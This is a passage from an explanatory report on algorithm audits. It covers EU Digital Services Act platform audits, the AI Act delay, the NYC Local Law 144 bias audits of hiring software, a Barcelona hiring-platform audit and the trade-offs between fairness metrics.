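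White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported in July that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures for the Act were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the provider of a CV tool has to decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy means, and an authority that disagrees has no agreed method to cite. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards remain late. The duties now begin in December 2027, whether or not the standards are ready.

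The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim that they acknowledged the practical difficulties but warned that a delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights while AI was changing quickly. They also questioned whether the Commission's proposed movable deadline would leave companies unsure of the law. The fixed dates address the concern about legal uncertainty but not the one about fundamental rights.

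The EDPB and EDPS had more influence on registration. The Commission wanted to drop the duty to register systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly to avoid public scrutiny. Lawmakers kept the duty but, to reduce costs, deleted two items from the registration entry: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The public will still see that a provider has claimed an exemption and on which legal condition, but only the authorities can ask for the reasoning.

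In a 2021 opinion, the two data protection bodies also opposed exempting systems already on the market, and they referred back to that opinion in 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The exemption remains, and the European Union has clarified that it covers later copies of the same model. If the provider sells the first copy of its CV tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool to private employers without an assessment or a database entry until it significantly changes the design.

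The standards are late, which justifies giving older systems more time to comply but not exempting many of them permanently. Lawmakers set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and they could have done the same for tools sold to private employers.

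## Transparency checks of large platforms in the EU

The AI Act does not require regular outside audits of most high-risk systems, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required such audits of the largest online services since 2023. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Booking.com and Wikipedia.

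Several of these duties concern algorithms. A platform must publish the main factors that determine which posts or videos it recommends, and the largest platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know to be minors, or use sensitive data such as political opinions or health to target advertisements at anyone.

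### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires large platforms to have an independent auditor assess, at least once a year, whether they comply with their duties under the DSA and with any codes of conduct they have signed. They must give the auditor access to their data and premises and answer questions.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this arrangement makes reports more lenient. As safeguards, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act bans fees that depend on the audit's result and bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. The platform must also change auditors after ten consecutive years.

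The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform uses to measure its own compliance.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

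Each conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute confidence, and an auditor who cannot reach it must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

If an auditor finds, for example, that a video app switches personalised recommendations back on every time the user closes it, the auditor could give a negative conclusion on the relevant duty and recommend a permanent setting by a certain date. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report describing what it will do. If it rejects the recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other measures it has taken. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit is completed. It also publishes the implementation report, and can remove confidential information from both.

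### How auditors gather evidence

In the first round, auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. It offers five ways to gather evidence, which an auditor could apply to the video app as follows:

| Method | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | Reads the code that runs when a user switches off personalisation |
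| Observation | Watches someone else carry out a process | Watches an engineer change the setting on a test account |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks the engineer which data the feed still uses |
| Confirmation | Obtains evidence directly from a third party | Asks a data supplier whether it still sends information on users who opted out |
| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Opens an account, changes the setting and examines the feed |

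The Commission's rules require auditors to test the platform's internal controls and analyse its compliance with every duty, including by analysing how its algorithms work. If auditors have reasonable doubts about compliance, they must also test the algorithms. Suggested methods are simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

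An auditor who has no doubts about a platform's compliance can avoid most testing. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel found that the first audit reports described tests only vaguely and gave no sign of large-scale testing. The accounting firm EY, which audited YouTube, wrote that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

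The criteria were also weak. Auditors are supposed to start from the platform's own benchmarks, and EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. For example, the DSA requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, and EY reported Facebook's own definition of 72 hours. Holznagel objects that this tests a platform against its own reading of the law. Campaigners had complained that profiling on Facebook did not stay off after users switched it off, but EY did not mention the problem.

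The benchmarks are still useful to outsiders, who couldn't see before the audits that Facebook had chosen 72 hours. Auditors can also set their own standards. FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to judge whether they were in plain language.

### Four audits of the same three duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors handled the same duties on different platforms. It covers four reports from the first round, about 180 pages in all, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG wrote the TikTok report and EY wrote the other three. For each platform and each of three duties, the paper records what the auditor said it had done, what evidence it cited and what it concluded.

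| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked properly throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
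| Avoid targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with banned keywords |

EY gave neither a method nor a figure for YouTube's "reasonable accuracy". With both, readers could have judged whether the accuracy was good enough. For example, if EY had tested the system on 400 accounts known to belong to minors and the system had classified 40 of them as adults, EY could have reported a miss rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 13%.

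On Facebook and Instagram, Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors, which is stricter than the law requires. But because a user's stated age is accepted, a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 no longer treat a stated age as sufficient on its own.

None of the checks on sensitive data could rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "people with diabetes" might reach many of them by targeting people interested in sugar-free recipes, which a keyword filter would not detect.

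KPMG was the most open about what it could not verify. It wrote that it lacked the evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommendation algorithms during the audited period. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern holds, a platform does better with an auditor who does not disclose gaps in the evidence. Giving a negative conclusion for lack of evidence also conflicts with the Commission's rules, which require reasonable assurance that the platform broke the law. An auditor who lacks evidence should instead withhold a conclusion and explain why.

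However, the pattern rests on one report in which KPMG wrote frankly, and KPMG may have been the stricter firm. The researchers could read only the public versions, and confidential annexes may contain accuracy figures and test methods. The comparison on minors is also uneven, because the duty on which KPMG withheld its opinion is broader than the one about advertisements.

The difficulty KPMG described applies to every platform. ISAE 3000 comes from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes it. Recommendation algorithms, however, keep learning from new data, and engineers constantly adjust them. If a fault disables the video app's opt-out for 30 consecutive days, an auditor who tests it on one random day of the year has about an 8% chance of noticing, while testing every 30 days would catch it.

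### Simulated users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users, a method that researchers and journalists already use. An auditor creates accounts with chosen ages, interests and habits. Bots or paid volunteers then use the accounts according to a script, and the auditor records what the platform shows them. Automated accounts can run for weeks, which would help detect faults that come and go. Outsiders can also run these tests without relying on the platform's documents.

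The worked example by Solarova and colleagues tests the ban on profiling minors for advertising. One set of accounts is for users aged 14 to 17 and the other for users aged 18 to 25. Each account has an interest, such as beauty, gaming or fitness, and the auditor balances interests, genders and EU countries across both sets. The auditor first builds up a history for each account by searching for and watching videos on its topic. The auditor then uses each account for up to an hour a day, for example over 20 days, and counts the advertisements that match its interest. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors if the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts.

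That last step needs work. Suppose that 40% of the advertisements shown to adults match their interests, against 30% of those shown to minors. With 100 advertisements in each group, and treating each as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is then not statistically significant, and the platform fails. With 1,000 advertisements in each group, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the gap becomes clearly significant. The platform would now escape the finding, although it treats minors exactly as before. The law also bans these advertisements for known minors altogether, so showing them fewer than adults is not enough.

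The same data allow a better comparison, between young gaming fans and young fitness fans. If the platform ignores minors' interests, both groups should see about the same number of gaming advertisements. Even a clear difference would not prove that the platform uses those interests, because advertisers may place gaming advertisements next to gaming videos regardless of who is watching.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Auditors need separate software for each platform and must adapt it to each question. Researchers mostly write the scripts by intuition, so the accounts behave less naturally than real people and cover only a small part of what users do. A recent study found that such audits are hard to replicate. The simulated minors would presumably state their age when they sign up, so the test would miss children who pose as adults.

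Auditors cannot use simulated accounts to examine a platform's staffing, security or complaints procedures. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose using them in addition to conventional audits, which cover far more of the law.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Most of the auditors' conclusions on individual duties are positive, although their overall opinions look alarming. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

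| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The contrast arises because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and each independently had a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies.

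Auditors do not consistently apply the rule that one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every 2024 report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, so 18 of the 19 should have been negative overall. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted 18 negative reports, but KPMG's figure of 84% corresponds to 16.

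The improvement on individual duties is probably partly real. KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommendation algorithms in 2025, although auditors still wanted platforms to explain better how much weight each factor carries. The hardest duty was to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of the 2025 reports were negative.

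But the three shares for single duties add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If a platform has 100 duties and 10 negative conclusions, and its next auditor withholds an opinion on five of those 10, the negative share drops from 10% to about 5%, even if the platform has changed nothing. The two rounds also cover different services. Four were new in 2025, including the pornography site Stripchat, which received the only fully positive opinion. Two more, the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published their reports by December 2025.

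The 2026 reports were still coming out in early December, so comparable totals were not yet available. The audits now also cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the services that signed it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies compare their protection of minors with the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and threaten their privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

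### How X changed its auditor

The largest services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviewed all 19 reports from the first round of audits and found that only FTI, in its audit of X, gave negative conclusions on these duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising affected these risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but did not provide the assessment. FTI also criticised how X treated its policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk, although leaving the posts up can also create risk.

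X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round of audits. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X.

According to KPMG's figures, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any of X's duties in 2025, but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram. On 5 December 2025, shortly after the reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, following an investigation that began in 2023.

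X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically to keep auditors independent. X's motive can only be inferred, but BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. X could therefore expect a report with fewer conclusions.

In its report on Facebook, EY considered its evidence insufficient for a conclusion because the Commission's investigation might produce important evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that another reason auditors withhold conclusions is that they fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

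Holznagel replies that Article 37 makes no exception for duties under investigation. Auditors could reasonably withhold a conclusion if a platform had denied them access, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. If the evidence is sensitive, the platform can redact it in the public version. FTI had also shown that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation.

Holznagel has the better argument. The standard is high confidence, not certainty, because there may always be evidence that an auditor has not seen. The Commission's rules also treat outside signs of trouble as grounds for reasonable doubt, which obliges the auditor to run tests. An open investigation is an obvious sign, so it should lead to more testing. The auditors' practice can instead leave a duty without a conclusion for years while an investigation and any appeals continue.

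### ChatGPT's first audit

The next audits will include the chatbot ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act that day, bringing the number of services with these duties to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

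The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must complete the first report within a year of that date. OpenAI's first audit report is therefore due around the end of 2027, and the public may not see it until spring 2028.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the DSA designation applies to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Under the Commission's audit rules, auditors of chat functions built on large language models are to examine the provider's own controls first and then choose tests accordingly. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors will have to ask many questions repeatedly to measure how often it gives dangerous advice.

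### What transparency can mean in an audit

An auditor who calls an algorithm transparent may mean that the platform discloses how the algorithm works, that the platform explains individual results to users, or that the algorithm behaves as disclosed.

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to check. If a video app's terms list watch time, likes and location as the main factors behind its recommendations, an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the list exists and is readable.

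A platform's explanation of why it showed a user a particular video can be false. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether each video came with an explanation would have missed these false explanations.

An auditor could check whether a platform's recommendations match its published list of main factors by creating pairs of accounts that differ in a single respect. If watch time is a main factor, recommendations should diverge between two accounts that differ only in how long they watch cooking videos. If they also diverge between accounts that differ only in phone model, the list may be missing a factor.

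EY compared the factors YouTube publishes for its algorithm with the company's documentation and code. That can confirm that the algorithm uses the listed factors, but not how strongly each one affects what people see. The Commission's rules require auditors to check that published information contains no errors or omissions serious enough to mislead. A list of correct factors would therefore fail if it left out the most influential one. To discover that omission, an auditor needs either experiments with accounts or internal data on how much each factor counts.

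## Bias tests of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use hiring software to commission a bias audit of it every year and publish a summary. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), this was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audit involves little more than calculating how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, compared with the group it selects most often.

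The city council passed the law, *Int. No. 1894-A*, in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces it, then held two rounds of rule-making and postponed the start twice.

### Which tools count

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The agency's rules are narrower. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a manager's judgement.

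If an employer ranks applicants by a total made up of 40% for the software's score, 35% for an interview and 25% for references, the law requires an audit of the software because its score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 35% for the score and 40% for the interview, the law no longer requires an audit, although the software still scores the same people in the same way. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the city keeps no register of the tools in use.

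Groves and colleagues (2024) analyzed the public comments on the draft rules. They found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits (cited in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

### What employers must do

The law places duties on employers and employment agencies. It places none on the companies that develop the software, because a city can regulate employers on its own territory but not software companies based elsewhere.

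An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the result. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit in the jobs section of its website, where it should be easy to find.

Candidates who live in the city must also receive notice at least 10 days in advance, according to the official bill summary quoted by the trade association CDIA. The employer must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request a different selection process. But the employer does not have to grant the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it, so a candidate who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

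The penalty is $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day of unlawful use counts separately and there is no cap, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. At the top rate, a full year would cost $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law leaves open whether to count violations per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the total penalty for a breach is uncertain.

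### Calculating the impact ratio

Some tools sort applicants into those who go forward and those who do not. For these, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group. Other tools give everyone a score, and for these the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio compares groups:

selection rate = people selected in the group / people assessed in the group

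scoring rate = people in the group above the sample median / people scored in the group

impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest rate of any group

The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit contains 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

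Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its obligations under the law and can go on using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and 0.3 is far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer may be liable for a discriminatory effect unless it can show that the tool is related to the job, that the business needs it, and that no less discriminatory method would do. A low ratio on a company's website could therefore help a rejected applicant sue.

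The ratio, like error rates, is uncertain when groups are small. If a tool selects 10 of 25 applicants from one group, and the top group's selection rate is exactly 50%, the ratio is 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.18.

### Equal at the median, unequal at the top

Two groups can have equal scoring rates but very different chances of getting an interview. Suppose that a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and that 250 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, and 70 of them are men. Then 14% of the men (70 out of 500) and 6% of the women (30 out of 500) get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 6 divided by 14, or 0.43.

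This happens when men's scores are more spread out, with more men at both the top and the bottom. If men's and women's scores both followed bell curves with the same median, the standard deviation for men would have to be about 1.4 times that for women. The opposite distortion can also occur, where a group with a poor scoring rate does well among the top scorers.

Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. They want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

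Pooled data can also hide differences. The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's cut-offs and job requirements lead the tool to select 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another's lead it to select 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because the tool selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women overall. Both employers may post the pooled audit. An employer can also rely on an audit that contains none of its own data.

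### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit that employers, software companies and auditors posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

About three quarters of the reports used records from real hiring. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, and the source was unclear in the rest. In some audits that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so the ratios would be near 1.0 for large groups no matter how biased the real tool was.

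In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Wright and colleagues, who studied a smaller set of reports, found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit with many ratios can easily include a low one even if low ratios are rare. If an audit has 20 ratios and each independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Some of the low ratios probably reflect small samples rather than bias, but readers cannot tell which ones if an audit omits confidence intervals.

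Auditors also applied the formula differently. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no ratio should be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group.

The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, which makes it harder to follow a tool over time. The other 12 are not necessarily violations, since an employer that has stopped using a tool doesn't need a new audit, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Some 2024 reports added little because they appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. Without a version number, readers could not tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers and auditors also posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier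 results.

Another problem was that several employers seemed to have published the same numbers. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies published reports on the interview software HireVue that probably included results from the same analysis. The rules on pooling may permit this, but an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably assume that the figures describe hiring at JetBlue.

The law has no pass mark, so some companies set their own. One auditor wrote that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

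### Applicants with no recorded group

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they do not have to estimate the effect on the ratios. In the sample, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose that a tool selects 40 of the 100 known members of a group, and that the top group's selection rate is 50%. The published ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants have no recorded group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. If a is the number of known applicants in the group, s the number of those selected, and x the number of unknown applicants, then

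s/(a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x).

If the tool rejected all 50, the group's selection rate is 40 out of 150, or 26.7%, and the ratio is 0.53. If it selected all 50, the rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%, and the ratio is 1.2. The group would then have the highest selection rate, and the auditor would have to compare the other groups with it. So a published ratio of 0.8 is consistent with either a severe disadvantage or a clear advantage for the group.

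When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by using records they already have, which show whether the tool selected each applicant whose demographics are unknown. If it selected 20 of the 50 and rejected 30, the group's lowest possible selection rate is 40 out of 130 and its highest is 60 out of 120. The ratio must then be between 0.62 and 1.0. For this purpose, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the rates for people with unknown demographics.

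### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or commissioned one and kept the results private. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance".

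Not publishing an audit may also be cheaper. The highest fine for a year is about half a million dollars, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit might provide the evidence for one. Employers with bad results therefore have the most reason not to publish. This may partly explain why 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8, and it means nobody can use those ratios to estimate how biased hiring software in New York is overall.

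Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues reported serious problems obtaining the data they needed, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. They also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that an employer acting in bad faith could choose the most flattering data and still comply. Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the software company's training data or the inner workings of the model.

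### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found the enforcement system "ineffective".

The city agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these concerned the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the employers had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

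The agency took its 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had published something. So the review could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious breach.

For those cases the agency relied on complaints. To test this, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. 75% of the calls never reached the agency because operators misrouted them. One operator advised the caller to complain to the employer.

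Six months earlier, the agency's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. Even with a working telephone line, few complaints would be weak evidence of good conduct, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone whether that software needed an audit.

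The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose help it had hardly used. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. It said that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though it is unlikely to find such evidence without looking for it.

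### Enforcement since the review

The agency has changed a good deal since Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first months, which included a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases it describes fell under Local Law 144.

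WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. This makes cases under Local Law 144 more likely. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

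Other places have not copied the yearly audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to tell workers when they use AI. Connecticut's law, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Although employers in New York have a reason to avoid publishing their results, those in Connecticut will have a reason to test, because courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

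### An audit of outcomes in use

A much broader audit, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026), examined hiring through Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency. An analyst there receives a vacancy from an employer, searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and draws up a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022 and followed candidates from registration towards hiring.

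Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists look different once they are broken down by type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
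| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 0.77. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. They may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

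TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records when they do. Barcelona Activa does not know how the platform ranks people, because the company behind it treats the method as a trade secret. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not determine how much of each gap came from the software, the analysts or the mix of applicants. The data did not cover skills or experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The same candidate can appear in many pairings, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values in the paper suggest.

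The gap also shrank over time. In 2017 the shortlisting rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women, and by 2022 the difference was below 1.3 points. Shortlisting rates fell by half over the period as competition apparently increased, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the decrease was a real narrowing, though nobody knows the cause. An auditor would therefore have reported a much larger gap in 2017 than in 2022.

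An audit of the Barcelona system under New York's Local Law 144 could easily have missed the gaps in the table, because the auditor would not have had to break the results down by salary, working hours or age. Galdón-Clavell, who works at the auditing company Eticas, argues that such an audit would have declared the system free of discrimination. That claim goes too far, because the law requires no verdict and an auditor would probably have measured shortlisting instead of hiring.

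### Why fairness measures conflict

The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group. An auditor could instead compare how often the tool wrongly rejects qualified people in each group, or what share of the people it selects from each group are qualified. A tool can show bias on one of these measures and not on another, even when the auditor calculates them all correctly.

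Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Qualified people wrongly rejected | 20% | 20% |
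| Selected people who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The tool has the same error rates for men and women, but their selection rates give an impact ratio of 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. An employer who looks only at the selected candidates will also find that a smaller share of the women than of the men are qualified, which could contribute to prejudice against women.

The employer could lower the cut-off for women until the selection rates match. The tool would then wrongly reject a smaller share of qualified women than of qualified men, and the share of selected women who are qualified would probably fall further. As long as the proportion of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, no tool that selects any qualified people can make the last three rows of the table equal for both.

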